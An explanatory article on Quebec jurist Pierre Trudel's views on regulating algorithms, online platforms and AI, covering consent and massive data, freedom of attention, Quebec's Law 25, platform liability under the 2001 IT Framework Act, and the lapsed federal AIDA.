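# Pierre Trudel on regulating AI, algorithms and platforms in Quebec

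## Who is Pierre Trudel, and which laws does he write about?

Pierre Trudel is a Quebec jurist who specialises in information law, the law on producing, circulating and using information. The field includes media law, privacy and internet law. He is professor emeritus at the Université de Montréal, taught the subject for more than 40 years, and has written a column for Le Devoir, a Montreal daily. His early work dealt largely with broadcasting. He has since turned to the internet, the companies that run online platforms, and the algorithms those companies use to choose what people see and to make decisions about them.

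Trudel (2024), in a set of lecture slides titled *La culture numérique*, argued that people's rights and duties online come as much from "default norms", the rules that a technical system's design or settings impose on its users, as from the laws of states. For example, a social network that makes new profiles public unless the user changes a setting has in effect made a privacy rule without legislation. In Trudel's account, governments can no longer claim full sovereignty over what happens online, but their rules still matter because they create risks for the companies concerned. He also holds that online activity cuts across the categories into which legislatures and public bodies have divided the law, which helps to explain why his writing covers broadcasting, privacy, civil liability and AI.

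### Career

Trudel has belonged to the Quebec Bar since 1977. According to an undated biography, *Pierre Trudel*, on the Canadian Technology Law Association's website, he was research director of the federal Task Force on Broadcasting Policy from 1986 to 1988. Those dates may be slightly late, since the task force, under Gerald Caplan and Florian Sauvageau, delivered its main report in September 1986. The task force's work helped prepare the Broadcasting Act of 1991. Canada has long imposed public obligations on private broadcasters through licences, conditions and a specialised regulator, and Trudel knew this system well before he wrote about platforms.

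From 1990 to 1995 he directed the Centre de recherche en droit public (CRDP), the public law research centre at the Université de Montréal, which goes back to a research group of 1962. According to the centre's annual report for 2023 (CRDP, 2024), its scholars worked from the 1980s on how different systems of rules interact, and their collaborations with other universities contributed to a current of thought that called itself the Montreal school. The school challenged legal positivism, roughly the view that law consists of what recognised authorities such as legislatures and courts lay down. Its members also studied professional, technical and community rules. Trudel's claim that software settings work as norms fits that tradition. The CRDP still cites him and his colleague Véronique Guèvremont for the point that any cultural policy must now take digital platforms into account.

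He then became the first holder of the L.R. Wilson chair on information technology law and electronic commerce, from 2003 to 2015. He was also a visiting professor at Laval, Paris II and Namur. The Royal Society of Canada, the country's national academy, elected him to its Academy of Social Sciences in 2017. His profile there, *M. Pierre Trudel*, credits him with pioneering work on the theory of information law in both analogue and digital settings. The profile is not an independent assessment, since he is a member of the academy, but his election was a judgment by other scholars.

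*Cyberjustice et intelligence artificielle* (Benyekhlef, 2026), the programme of a summer school held in June 2026, lists Trudel as professor emeritus at the CRDP, though several biographies still in circulation give his outdated title of full professor. He remains active, and on 8 June he took part in the school's round table on "informational sovereignty", meaning a state's control over its own information and technology. Karim Benyekhlef, who runs the university's Cyberjustice Laboratory, framed the discussion around Western dependence on American software and data centres, with free software and national preference in public purchasing among the possible remedies. This framing is Benyekhlef's and is not evidence of what Trudel argued.

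It is unclear whether Trudel still writes his column in Le Devoir as of December 2026. His slides of June 2024 describe him as a regular columnist there, but the biography in the 2026 programme does not mention the column, perhaps because it has ended or perhaps because it was not relevant to an academic programme. An anthropologist also named Pierre Trudel has written in the Quebec press, so some older columns under that name may not be his.

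### Advisory work

Governments have asked for his advice several times. In 2018 the federal government appointed him to a seven-member panel, chaired by former telecommunications executive Janet Yale, that reviewed Canada's telecommunications and broadcasting laws and reported in January 2020. In 2022 he and Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, co-chaired the expert group that advised the Department of Canadian Heritage on harmful online content. Parliament is still considering the subject. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that Laidlaw testified at the committee hearings on Bill C-34, the federal online safety bill. Trudel also took part in a 2023 study for Quebec's justice ministry that made proposals on the duties of companies that run digital systems.

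Judging by two short biographies, from 2024 and 2026, Trudel is a commentator on AI regulation who has advised governments on neighbouring subjects. Nothing in them shows that he helped to make Quebec's AI policy. They give him no role in the Montreal Declaration, a statement of ethical principles for AI that the Université de Montréal launched and its drafters published in 2018. Nor do they connect him with Obvia, a Quebec research network that studies the social effects of AI, or with the 2023 public consultation on regulating AI run by the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, which advises the provincial government. They mention no appearance before a National Assembly committee on AI. The mandates they list are federal ones on communications law, along with a seat on a commission on academic freedom that Quebec's federation of university professors set up. Short biographies omit a good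 deal, however, and he may have sent in a brief or attended a session.

### Ottawa, Quebec and the laws in question

Canada's constitution dates from 1867 and assigns neither the internet nor AI to one level of government. Ottawa has power over telecommunications and broadcasting, criminal law, and trade between provinces and with other countries. The provinces have power over "property and civil rights", a broad heading that covers contracts, consumer protection and civil liability, and they run education and most health care. A social media post can therefore fall under both federal and provincial law. If it defames someone in Quebec, the victim can sue under Quebec's Civil Code. If it wilfully promotes hatred against an identifiable group, the federal Criminal Code applies.

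Privacy is the messiest case because Ottawa and Quebec each have a privacy law for private companies. The federal law exempts many Quebec businesses for data they handle inside the province, because Quebec's law is equivalent. It still covers banks, telephone companies, and personal information that crosses a border in the course of business.

The division also limits what any one bill can achieve. MediaPolicy.ca reported that during the hearings on Bill C-34, Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a physician at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, asked for online safety rules to be combined with education about the online world and better access to mental health services. Education and mental health services are largely provincial matters, so a federal bill on platforms can do little about them.

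Six laws and bills recur in the debates that concern Trudel. Two come from Quebec's National Assembly and four from the federal Parliament.

- 2001, IT Framework Act (Quebec). This is the Act to establish a legal framework for information technology, or LCCJTI in French. It gives electronic documents the same legal value as paper ones and sets out when an intermediary, meaning a company that hosts, carries or indexes content made by others, is liable for that content. In force.
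- 2021, Law 25 (Quebec). It reformed the province's privacy statutes and added rules on fully automated decisions. In force; its last provisions took effect in September 2024.
- 2022, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA (federal). It would have placed obligations on those who build or run "high-impact" AI systems. Never passed; it lapsed with the rest of Bill C-27 when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.
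- 2023, Online Streaming Act (federal). It extends the Broadcasting Act to online services such as Netflix and Spotify. Passed; it became law in April 2023.
- 2023, Online News Act (federal). It obliges the largest platforms to bargain with news organisations over payment for news. Passed; it became law in June 2023 and took effect that December.
- 2026, Bill C-34 (federal). It would make large social media platforms and major AI chatbots take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to children, a duty of diligence or "duty of care". Before a House of Commons committee in December 2026.

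AIDA was the only one of the six devoted to AI. In January 2026, a year after AIDA lapsed, the House of Commons committee on access to information, privacy and ethics was still hearing witnesses on AI and how to regulate it, according to its official transcripts, *Témoignages* (2026). The others deal with AI through another subject, such as privacy in Law 25 or child safety in Bill C-34.

Bill C-34 is also the only one still moving through Parliament. Known as the Safe Social Media Act, it would create a Digital Safety Act and a commission to enforce it, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). The government tabled the bill on 10 June 2026, and The Canadian Press' *QuickQuotes* (2026) described it that day as a measure to block children under 16 from platforms that lack sufficient safeguards. The House debated it in October. Its heritage committee then planned at least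 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November, according to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) by Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor and critic of the bill. By 5 December one day of public testimony remained, with amendments to follow in the new year. The governing Liberals have a majority, so the minister responsible, Marc Miller, will largely decide which amendments succeed. Anything Trudel has written about the bill so far concerns a text that may still change.

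### What he has left on record

Trudel's views are scattered over texts of very different kinds, and some are much better evidence than others.

Trudel's books and scholarly articles explain his reasoning at length and cite the statutes and judgments it rests on, so they are the first place to look for a point of legal doctrine. Two of the books have long been reference works in French: *Droit de la radio et de la télévision*, which he wrote with France Abran, and *Droit du cyberespace*, which he wrote with Abran, Benyekhlef and Sophie Hein. Later publications deal with the civil liability of journalists, a person's right to their own image, the legal status of search engines, and false news on social networks. The older texts can show where his ideas began, but not what he thinks of recommendation algorithms. For example, Trudel (2000), in *Quel droit et quelle régulation dans le cyberespace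 ?*, asked which law and what kind of regulation suited the online world, a year before Quebec passed the IT Framework Act and some years before Facebook or YouTube existed.

The entries in an academic publication list also differ in weight. Trudel's *Publications 2023* lists two articles. One is a one-page piece in the periodical *Droit Montréal* on who is responsible for content that goes viral. The other, on the use of human gut and skin bacteria as evidence in court, has ten authors from several disciplines, and the byline doesn't show which parts he wrote.

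The columns are the best guide to his opinion of a particular bill or scandal at the time it was in the news. He signs them alone and takes sides in them. They are short and written for general readers, with little room to cite legal authorities or address the strongest reply to his argument. A column can establish that he favoured a measure, but it is weaker support for a claim about what a statute requires, and the bill may have changed after publication.

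Lecture slides require more careful reading. The 2024 set is useful because it brings many of his themes together in ten pages, with notes that expand on the headings, but it mostly states conclusions. It also mixes his words with those of others. A hurried reader could easily credit Trudel with a passage on personal data as an inseparable whole, which he quotes with evident approval from the French media entrepreneur Pierre Bellanger.

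Testimony before a parliamentary committee is useful because the official transcript includes the witness's answers, even to members who disagree, and these can reveal qualifications missing from a column. But witnesses have only a few minutes for a statement and a few more with each questioner, so a remark made there should not outweigh a considered article.

Trudel's joint reports have had the closest connection with government, but they are the hardest to use as evidence of his own views. Seven people had to agree on the text of the 2020 report on communications law, so its recommendations show what Trudel was willing to sign, which may differ quite a bit from what he would have written alone. The same caution applies to the expert group on harmful content, which he co-chaired. It is much safer to attribute a joint recommendation to him when he has also argued for it under his own name.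 A resemblance between a report and a later bill does not prove influence, because governments do not have to follow the advice of the people they appoint.

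## Why does he think individual consent cannot control algorithms?

Trudel argues that individual consent cannot control algorithms because they work on data from whole populations, under rules that companies have already built into their software. One person's consent or refusal changes neither the data nor the rules. The point about software goes back to his early work on the law of cyberspace, and he makes the point about data most clearly in texts from 2024 and 2025.

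### Default norms and legal risk

A social network sets its default norms before users consent to them. People can accept its terms or stay away, but they cannot negotiate how it ranks posts or what it records. In his 2024 slides, Trudel warned that the conditions technical systems impose are not always compatible with fundamental rights or national laws. A user may therefore agree to terms that their own country's laws forbid.

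Trudel has long doubted that the state can completely overrule the software. In *Conversation with Pierre Trudel*, he told Gemma Domènech that one cannot reconstruct what people did in electronic environments from where they physically were. Some people welcomed this, he said, because they wanted the internet to be a separate, autonomous territory. But Wells reports in *Vers une gouvernance éthique de l’intelligence artificielle* that in 1998 Trudel defined regulation as the process that keeps a complex whole working, with the state, the market and civil society all involved to varying degrees. Two years later, Trudel argued that networks were changing how societies define and apply norms.

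Over the next decade he used the idea of risk to connect these rule-makers. Trudel (2009), in *Privacy Protection on the Internet*, applied it to personal information, and Trudel (2010), in *Web 2.0 Regulation*, to sites such as Wikipedia and YouTube, whose users supply most of the content. On this account, a norm takes effect when it creates enough risk that the people and companies concerned find it in their interest to comply. Anyone who can create such a risk can make rules, including a state that threatens a fine or a platform that threatens to close an account. Companies can also use their settings and practices to shift risk to others, for example by making users promise that they own whatever they upload.

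Trudel also uses risk to explain why national law applies unevenly online. A company with staff and advertisers in Quebec has something to lose there, while one with neither may ignore the province's courts. But if law works by creating risk, a company may decide that a small or unlikely fine is worth paying, so the regulator's budget can matter as much as the wording of the statute.

### Massive data

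Trudel's case against consent rests mainly on massive data, which is pooled from many people and objects and gets its value from the whole, not from any one record. People produce it as they move around and act near connected devices. Trudel argues that once companies have pooled this data, it concerns the community, whose interest in it is generally much more significant than any individual's.

His examples are Spotify playlists and programmatic advertising, in which software buys and places ads automatically. If a music service's software finds that people who like one singer tend to like another, it can suggest the second singer to a newcomer who has revealed almost nothing. The pattern still holds if one listener withdraws. Similarly, an advertiser looking for people who are about to move house pays for a prediction about strangers, drawn largely from other people's behaviour.

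Trudel uses Bellanger's example of the contact list to show a different problem. Anyone who gives an app access to their contacts, photos, diary or email also hands over other people's data, over which they have no rights. A woman who uploads her contacts to find friends may hand over her doctor's private number without the doctor's consent. This is a weaker argument against consent as such than the playlist example, because a legislature could require the doctor's consent too. Every playlist listener may have consented properly, yet nobody outside the company has examined what it does with their pooled data.

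Trudel cites the Cambridge Analytica scandal as an example of the "accidents" that follow. A Facebook personality quiz installed by roughly 300,000 people also collected data about their friends, and Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, obtained the data for use in election campaigns. Trudel argues that a law centred on individuals leaves the extraction of value from pooled data without meaningful supervision and deals with the damage afterward. But the scandal fits his contact-list argument better than his playlist one. The friends had not agreed to the quiz, so a well-enforced consent rule would have prevented much of what went wrong.

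Trudel has little patience with advice to change one's settings. He makes fun of people who tire of the connected world and suddenly give up Google and Instagram. He thinks such gestures are naive because they treat the matter as a contract between a user and a company that claims to care about our data. A stricter setting can protect the person who chooses it, for instance by hiding a profile from strangers, but it barely affects the pool of data collected from all users.

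In *Big data*, Trudel (2025) extends the argument to AI predictions of people's movements and health. Companies obtain the information with each person's "free and informed consent", but privacy laws were not designed to make anyone use a whole population's data responsibly. He concludes that the law should treat massive data as a collective resource. *From Big to Democratic Data*, a book chapter on AI and democracy, takes a similar view of where the value lies, citing Viljoen (2021) on what can be learned from the relations between different people's data.

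### Freedom of attention

Consent requires a person to be able to stop and think, and Trudel has argued separately that platforms make this harder. In a November 2023 talk, *Protéger l'activité expressive et la liberté d'attention*, he called for the law to protect freedom of attention, a person's ability to decide what to concentrate on. He starts from the American law professor Eugene Volokh's 1995 prediction that the internet would make speech cheap. Now that almost anyone with a phone can publish, Trudel argues, the scarce resource is listeners' attention, so protecting speakers against censorship is not enough. Freedom of expression also includes the freedom to receive information, and he treats freedom of attention as part of that.

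A television station gathered an audience, sold advertisers access to it, and was legally responsible for what it showed, so broadcasting law could deal with attention by regulating the station. Trudel (2012), in *Vers une régulation de l’audiovisuel sur internet, parallèles et différences*, had already contrasted this editorial responsibility with a logic of risk on the internet. On a platform, other people make most of the content, and the company earns money by using massive data to capture attention, so it has little financial reason to remove material that holds attention well. Trudel would require the company that profits to identify and manage the resulting risks.

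The techniques he means include endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, and likes that act as small rewards. He takes these examples from an article by Celia Zolynski, Marilou Le Roy and François Levin, who argue that such features exploit cognitive biases and warn that the line between manipulation and convenient design is blurred.

Trudel cites a 1951 case about radio broadcasts on public transport in Washington to show that the interest in controlling one's own attention is old. The federal appeals court sided with passengers who did not want to listen, and described their loss as one of "freedom of attention". The US Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1952, which weakens the precedent, and his slides do not mention the reversal. His better evidence is that the law on misleading advertising and fair election advertising already protects audiences against some abuses. He admits that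 it is hard to decide which ways of capturing attention should be illegal, since persuading people usually means attracting their attention first, and he offers no test for this in the talk.

### How far Law 25 goes

In June 2020, when it introduced the bill that became Law 25, the Quebec government promised in a press release, *Projet de loi 64*, to give citizens back "full control" of their personal information. Trudel's argument implies that no statute can do this by strengthening consent. Applying his criticism to Law 25 is a straightforward inference, but his 2024 slides and the published summary of his 2025 chapter criticise privacy law in general and don't mention Law 25. *LCCJTI+* (Gautrais, Trudel and Vermeys, 2023) dealt with the IT Framework Act.

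The law firm Lavery's marked-up copy of Quebec's private-sector privacy Act shows that the reform added section 12.1, which covers decisions that a company bases exclusively on automated processing of personal information. An example is when software rejects a loan application and no employee looks at it. The company must tell the applicant that the decision was automated, no later than when it announces the decision. If the applicant asks, it must disclose what personal information it used, the reasons and main factors behind the decision, and the applicant's right to correct the information. It must also let the applicant present their case to an employee who can review the decision.

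These duties apply whether or not the applicant consented. They give no right to refuse an automated decision, and they do not apply if a human takes a real part in making it. A feed's choice of the next video also probably does not count as a "decision" about the viewer. Section 12.1 therefore does not cover most of Trudel's concerns about recommendation algorithms.

Elsewhere the Act relies heavily on consent, which must be free, informed and given for specific purposes. A company that uses technology to identify, locate or profile people must tell them beforehand and explain how to activate those functions. Ledy Rivas Zannou, a doctoral candidate at the Université de Montréal, called for an end to the "myth of consent" in an article on such profiling, *Profilage en ligne et protection des renseignements personnels*. The Act also gives companies ways to build up massive data without consent.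 They may use de-identified information internally for research or statistics, and since 2023 they may anonymise information instead of destroying it. *Governing Human-Derived Data*, a Canadian essay, points out that privacy laws often exclude anonymised data even though it can still lead to biased AI outputs and collective harms.

Section 9.1 of Quebec's privacy law fits Trudel's theory of default norms very well. It requires companies that offer the public a product with privacy settings to start it at the most confidential setting, so users benefit without doing anything. Trudel's objection to changing one's settings applies less strongly here, because a default that covers everyone can shrink the pool of data.

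Quebec's privacy regulator now shares much of his diagnosis. In *Transparence et vie privée*, the Commission d’accès à l’information (2026) found that legislators had strengthened individual control in Law 25 without questioning it, and doubted that this approach protects privacy well enough. It wrote that Quebec's statutes still follow a "contractual model" and focus on collection more than use and on individuals more than the community. It also cited a 2024 international study that found at least one manipulative design feature on 97% of the websites and apps examined. The Commission would nevertheless keep consent and improve it, for instance by letting people send automated consent signals set to "no" by default. Its longer-term ideas include collective management of personal data.

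Trudel's own theory of risk suggests another weakness, which is that the Commission d'accès à l'information may have too few resources to make the threat of large fines credible. The maximum fine is C$25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, according to the government's release. But the Commission has only C$12.2 million and 92 authorised positions for 2026–27, to cover public access to documents as well as privacy.

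### The OpenAI investigation

An investigation of OpenAI shows how these laws apply to a system trained on massive data. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarises findings that the federal, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta regulators published on 6 May. The regulators examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had powered ChatGPT. More than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from publicly accessible web pages, including social media and forums where people had discussed their health or politics.

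The regulators accepted that developing ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, but found that OpenAI had collected far more personal information than it needed. This finding did not depend on consent, because privacy law limits what a company may collect even from people who agree. Trudel's description of a mere contract between user and company is therefore too simple.

OpenAI also argued that it could rely on implied consent, but the federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators rejected this because people would not have expected their public posts to be used to train a model. Quebec's regulator found that OpenAI had not adequately documented how it had informed people or, where necessary, obtained their consent. It also found that ChatGPT's settings should have kept users' chats out of training by default. The norm set by that default conflicted with a Quebec statute, as Trudel says can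 happen.

People had difficulty exercising their individual rights once their data had been pooled. OpenAI gave people access to their information in the training data only when it could verify that the information was uniquely theirs. Someone with a common name might learn only that the name appeared there. The company said it could not remove a person's information from a model already trained on it, so it blocked the information from ChatGPT's answers and filtered it out of future training data.

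The regulators reached different conclusions from the same facts. The federal office considered the matter conditionally resolved because OpenAI had already introduced some measures, such as a filter that masks names and phone numbers in training data, and had promised others. Quebec's regulator left consent and data retention unresolved. British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, the consent their laws require for scraped data. OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings. It had retired both models by April 2025, more than a year before the regulators published their findings.

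This supports Trudel's view of consent more than his claim that nobody supervises the extraction of value. Four public bodies examined that extraction as a privacy matter, and OpenAI changed some of its practices during the investigation. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial counterparts also noted "easily foreseeable" individual and social harms beyond privacy, but their mandates did not allow them to address those harms.

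### Who holds a collective interest?

If massive data are a collective resource, it is unclear who should make decisions about them for the community. The state could, but it also collects data about its citizens and may want more. A data trust, in which people hand their data to a trustee, depends on each person choosing to join, so it has the same problem with consent. It is also unclear which community is meant, since a streaming service's data may cover listeners in a hundred countries.

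A collective interest could also weaken the rights people already have. Anne-Sophie Hulin, who studies data-sharing projects in Quebec, including in health, asks in *La gouvernance des données en droit civil québécois* how to prevent collective use of data from leading to more violations of individuals' rights. Suppose a hospital network wants to share patient records for research that would benefit the whole province. A patient who objects is in a weak position if the law starts from Trudel's view that the community's interest is generally more significant.

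Trudel partly answers this when he writes that privacy protection applies again if someone uses pooled data in a way that can identify a person. The collective interest would therefore add to individual rights rather than replace them. This helps the patient only if anonymous data stays anonymous, and the Commission d'accès à l'information warns that the risk of re-identification grows as technology improves.

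The summary of Trudel's 2025 chapter suggests that legislatures would hold the interest, since it says collective status would justify laws to protect or restore the data sovereignty of democratic states. That gives a parliament a reason to act, but doesn't explain what a citizen could do if parliament used the data badly. The 2024 slides put a question mark after "a collective right to massive data", while Trudel is much firmer about the duties companies should have when they process it.

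## What would he require of companies that run platforms and AI?

Trudel's most detailed answer is in the 2023 study of the IT Framework Act that he wrote for Quebec's justice ministry with Vincent Gautrais and Nicolas Vermeys, two colleagues at the Université de Montréal. They delivered it on 28 November, with 21 proposals. They would require platforms to look for the dangers their services create, reduce those dangers and let outsiders check the results. They would place similar duties on companies that use AI, but describe them in much less detail.

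None of the chapters has an individual byline. The liability chapter is probably close to Trudel's own view, because its passage on freedom of attention matches slides from his talk that month almost word for word. The chapters on regulatory methods and security are weaker evidence of what he thinks.

### Control and knowledge in the 2001 Act

Under the IT Framework Act, a company's liability for a document depends on whether the company controls the document and what it knows about it. Control means deciding what to distribute, whether to distribute it and who receives it. A newspaper controls its articles, so it is liable for them from the moment it publishes them. An intermediary is normally liable only after it learns that someone is using its service for something illegal.

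Section 22 applies this rule to hosts, such as social networks, and to search engines. If a Facebook user posts a stranger's intimate photos, Facebook is not liable at first but may become so if it learns of the photos and does not act promptly. Sections 36 and 37 protect, on certain conditions, companies that only transmit documents or store them to make transmission more efficient. None of these companies has to monitor everything that passes through its systems. Quebec's Superior Court took this view of search engines in *A.B. v. Google* (2023), but accepted that Google could be liable once it knew of an illegal use.

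Gautrais and colleagues mention section 35, alongside Law 25, as an existing rule on automated decisions. It covers only sales through a "preprogrammed document", such as an online order form that processes a purchase without an employee. The seller must give customers a way to prevent or correct mistakes, like ordering 11 chairs instead of one, or risk having the sale cancelled. The section does not help a job applicant rejected by software.

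The liability rules suited the small sites that hosted blogs around 2001. Legislators in Europe and Quebec wanted people to speak freely online, so they avoided making hosts liable for everything their users wrote. Platforms have since become multinationals with extensive control over data, and they can monitor activity in ways nobody could in 2001, so Gautrais and colleagues doubt that a platform's duties should begin only when it learns of a particular problem.

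Yet they refuse to treat platforms as publishers. They write that intermediaries have neither the intention nor the ability to exercise editorial control. They add that Article 19.17 of the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico rules out holding intermediaries liable for users' content as if they had supplied it themselves. This is hard to reconcile with their view that platforms now have great control over what users do. They respond by proposing to regulate control over data and systems instead of over each post. They suggest a new provision after section 22 for platforms that control user data from the start, with particular attention to the largest.

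### Publishing and profiting

The principle behind these requirements is that companies that profit from massive data should manage the resulting risks. Trudel's slides contrast them with publishers, who answer for faults in what they publish. To win against a publisher, a claimant must show that a particular item was wrongful. A regulator dealing with a platform would instead ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps against a foreseeable kind of harm.

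Some companies fit both categories. A newspaper that sells targeted advertising on its website publishes articles and also profits from its readers' data. Chatbots are harder to classify. If a chatbot's output falsely attributes a criminal record to a real person, no other user wrote the text, so the company looks more like a publisher than a host, even though no editor chose the words. In the slides, Trudel treats AI mainly as a way to circulate messages and make fakes, and does not discuss this case.

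### What platforms would have to do

Gautrais and colleagues start from the premise that the law should apply equally online and offline. Traditional media may not identify a child victim of crime, for instance, but people on social networks regularly ignore such bans. Since liability under section 22 depends on what a company knows, they propose that public bodies look for illegal activity themselves, with help from consumer and child protection groups, instead of waiting for complaints. A platform notified by these bodies could hardly claim not to know about it. A judge would decide most disputes over whether content is illegal, quickly and if possible online. The study also recommends adding criteria to section 22 for when a company knows enough to be liable, but does not draft them.

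Networked regulation would keep Quebec's specialised regulators and make them work together. Someone using one app may be a consumer, a person with privacy rights and a citizen with a right to equal treatment, and Quebec has a separate body for each role. Rules on self-driving cars would stay in transport law, while the consumer protection authorities would handle advertising to consumers. The Act already provides for a harmonisation committee that could coordinate them, though Gautrais and colleagues concede that it achieved very little in 20 years.

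They would also copy some of the European Union's duties for platforms, so that Quebec could work with European regulators and benefit from their measures. In a footnote, they doubt that a Quebec or Canadian body could enforce fines on the European scale without a market the size of Europe's, which has more than 400 million consumers. But European regulators would not be obliged to pursue a complaint from Quebec.

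The various duties would share the aim of protecting attention. Platforms would have to detect and eliminate unfair practices and fraudulent uses of their systems, such as software that poses as ordinary commenters, which goes well beyond the present law. A company cannot detect fraud without monitoring its service to some extent, and Gautrais and colleagues do not explain how this duty would fit with the Act's rule that intermediaries need not monitor.

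The duty of diligence would vary with the risk, the platform's importance and its ability to act. A large video service for children would have to do more than a small hobby forum. The duty would be even heavier for a platform that carried intimate images shared without consent or live broadcasts of illegal acts.

Trudel would require a platform to identify the risks to the people concerned and choose precautions. The platform would then monitor its service to check whether its first assessment was right, and update its analysis continuously. It might also have to revise the analysis after a significant change to the service. A regulator would receive the assessment and the follow-up reports, and could approve the precautions or order more. The public could read the assessments and comment on them.

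A class action against Facebook, which Quebec's Court of Appeal authorised in 2022, shows why complaints alone are not enough. The plaintiff alleged that advertisers could keep job and housing advertisements from people because of characteristics such as age or sex. People who never saw an advertisement could not know what they had missed. A duty to assess risk would require the company to look for such discrimination itself. The duty could also encourage platforms to ban whole categories of lawful content as a precaution. Gautrais and colleagues warn against this but offer little to prevent it beyond review by the regulator and the public.

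A regulator must also be able to check what a company reports about its own software. For algorithmic accountability, the study proposes independent verification, and people affected by an algorithm should be able to learn on what basis it works. Gautrais and colleagues note that many experts consider a general transparency obligation unrealistic, and that some prefer a system like the one for medicines, whose makers must test the drugs' effects and share the results.

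Trudel goes further in his slides. He argues that authorities should keep online platforms off the market, as they do medicines, until experts have examined whether they work and are safe. Taken literally, this means approval before launch, which the joint study does not propose for platforms. The comparison is also weak in practice, because a medicine's formula stays the same after approval, while a company can change its ranking software every week.

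### Who answers for a deepfake advertisement?

Suppose a fraudster uses AI to make a video of a famous Quebec actor recommending a fake investment, and pays a social network to show it to retired people. A woman sees it on Sunday and sends the fraudster C$20,000. The actor reports the video on Monday, but the network leaves it up until Friday.

Under existing law, the fraudster is responsible for the video. The woman can sue for her money, the actor can sue for the use of his image, and the police can lay charges. But the fraudster may be abroad or impossible to identify, so both will seek a remedy from the network. If the network counts as a host under section 22, it is not liable for what happened before it knew of the fraud. It is probably not liable to the woman, who paid on Sunday, but it may be liable to someone who lost money on Wednesday.

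She could argue that the network was more than a host because it took money for the advertisement and its software helped determine who saw it. That looks a lot like control as Gautrais and colleagues define it. The network would reply that the advertiser made the video and chose the audience, and it would probably cite the trade agreement. She might win, but testing the point would be expensive with only C$20,000 at stake.

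Under the proposals, the fraudster would still be responsible for the video, and section 22 would still apply to the network. The network would also answer to a regulator for the precautions it had taken before Sunday. It would struggle to justify leaving fake celebrity endorsements off its list of risks. It might check advertisers' identities, much as a US law has required online marketplaces to do with high-volume sellers since 2023. It might also test whether its software directs suspicious advertisements to the people most likely to believe them. The regulator could order the network to act if it had done nothing, but the network would have met its duty if it had taken reasonable steps and missed this one video.

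The proposals would do more to prevent future frauds than to compensate the woman, who might still get nothing. Gautrais and colleagues describe a French law that makes an influencer, the influencer's agent and the advertiser jointly liable to victims, but they propose no such rule for platforms. She would have to rely on the ordinary law of fault and prove that the network's poor precautions caused her loss.

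Neither scheme gives a clear role to the company whose software made the video. Gautrais and colleagues consider a ban on such software unrealistic because film-makers and game designers use it too. They point out that general laws already apply to fakes, citing *R. v. Larouche*, a 2023 Quebec criminal case in which a man had used deepfake software to make child sexual abuse material. In the slides, Trudel relays a recommendation by researchers at Tilburg University in the Netherlands to regulate or ban tools intended for making deepfakes, and he doesn't object to it.

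Trudel is more definite about what people do with the tools. He wants courts to distinguish fakes meant to deceive from jokes, and says that any ban on falsehoods must rest on convincing evidence of the danger. In *L’hypertrucage*, Robichaud-Durand (2023) defines a deepfake partly by the aim of deceiving an audience, so an obvious parody would not count as one, however realistic it looked.

### Rules for AI, and the federal alternative

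For AI in general, Gautrais and colleagues would build on Quebec's existing Act, which regulates how people transfer, keep, consult and send documents. They would add "processing" to cover software that draws conclusions from data. A public body would make sure that certain AI systems met minimum conditions, and separate rules would deal with special cases such as self-driving cars or AI in schools. They discuss liability for AI only briefly, describing the trend towards risk-based regulation without settling who should compensate a person harmed by an AI system.

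They also recommend considering regulatory sandboxes for AI, in which a regulator tests rules with selected participants for a limited time. Small organisations may benefit most, since they often do not know which rules apply or cannot afford to follow them. For one small AI project involving a Quebec school board, compliance took more resources than development. But Gautrais and colleagues found little evidence that sandboxes work. In finance, where regulators first used them, sandboxes seem to have done more for competition than for regulation. The researchers therefore call for clear selection criteria, openness, adequate funding and a record of the points on which participants disagree.

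In 2023, the three Montreal professors jointly called AIDA, the federal alternative to their own proposals, "nebulous" because it left so much to later regulations.

Castets-Renard (2024), in *L'intelligence artificielle (IA)*, explains that AIDA would have required companies to assess the risks of harm and biased results, reduce them and monitor whether their measures worked. After criticism, the minister proposed seven classes of "high-impact" system, including those used for hiring, sorting patients by urgency and moderating online content. AIDA's requirements are close to the procedure Gautrais and colleagues want for platforms.

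The main differences are in enforcement. AIDA would have created a federal commissioner for AI, for whom the 2024 budget set aside C$5 million in the first year, while the Montreal study favours a network of existing regulators. AIDA also relied on criminal penalties, which Castets-Renard attributes to the limits of federal power. Quebec can change the rules of civil liability instead.

Castets-Renard regrets that AIDA banned no uses of AI, whereas the European Union prohibited eight, including social scoring. The Montreal study's chapter on liability contains no such bans either. Castets-Renard also reports critics' objection that risk-based rules come from product safety and may suit AI badly, because AI can threaten rights such as equality and privacy. This objection applies to Trudel's comparison with medicines. She still supports acting before a system reaches the market, since courts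 cannot always repair the damage afterwards.

### Are new duties needed, and who would define them?

Antoine Guilmain, a lawyer who advises companies on data protection, took a more cautious view before the House of Commons committee on access to information, privacy and ethics on 26 November 2025. Speaking for himself, he said legislators should assess the laws that already apply to AI and find the gaps before adding requirements. Gautrais and colleagues did much the same for one Quebec statute, so the disagreement is more about how much to ask of companies than about method.

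Guilmain told the committee that AIDA's repeated assessments would rarely be feasible. He also complained that Quebec puts impact assessments into almost every law, although most organisations cannot manage them. He would put more weight on staff training. He did agree with the Montreal professors that the latest version of AIDA referred to future regulations 70 times in 20 pages.

Guilmain's objection is stronger for a small firm that uses AI than for Meta or Google, which can afford to study their own risks. Varying duties with a platform's importance partly addresses the objection, but only if the smallest companies' duties are really light. The school board's experience suggests that legislators can easily get this wrong. Guilmain does not oppose all regulation, since he accepted that an AI law should follow a risk-based approach.

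Another difficulty is who decides what counts as a reasonable precaution. Gautrais and colleagues observe that statutes increasingly refer to technical standards, which require companies to write internal policies. They complain that these standards are numerous, often vague and expensive, and shaped by particular interests. If Quebec gave the standards a dominant place, it would give up some of its powers to private bodies.

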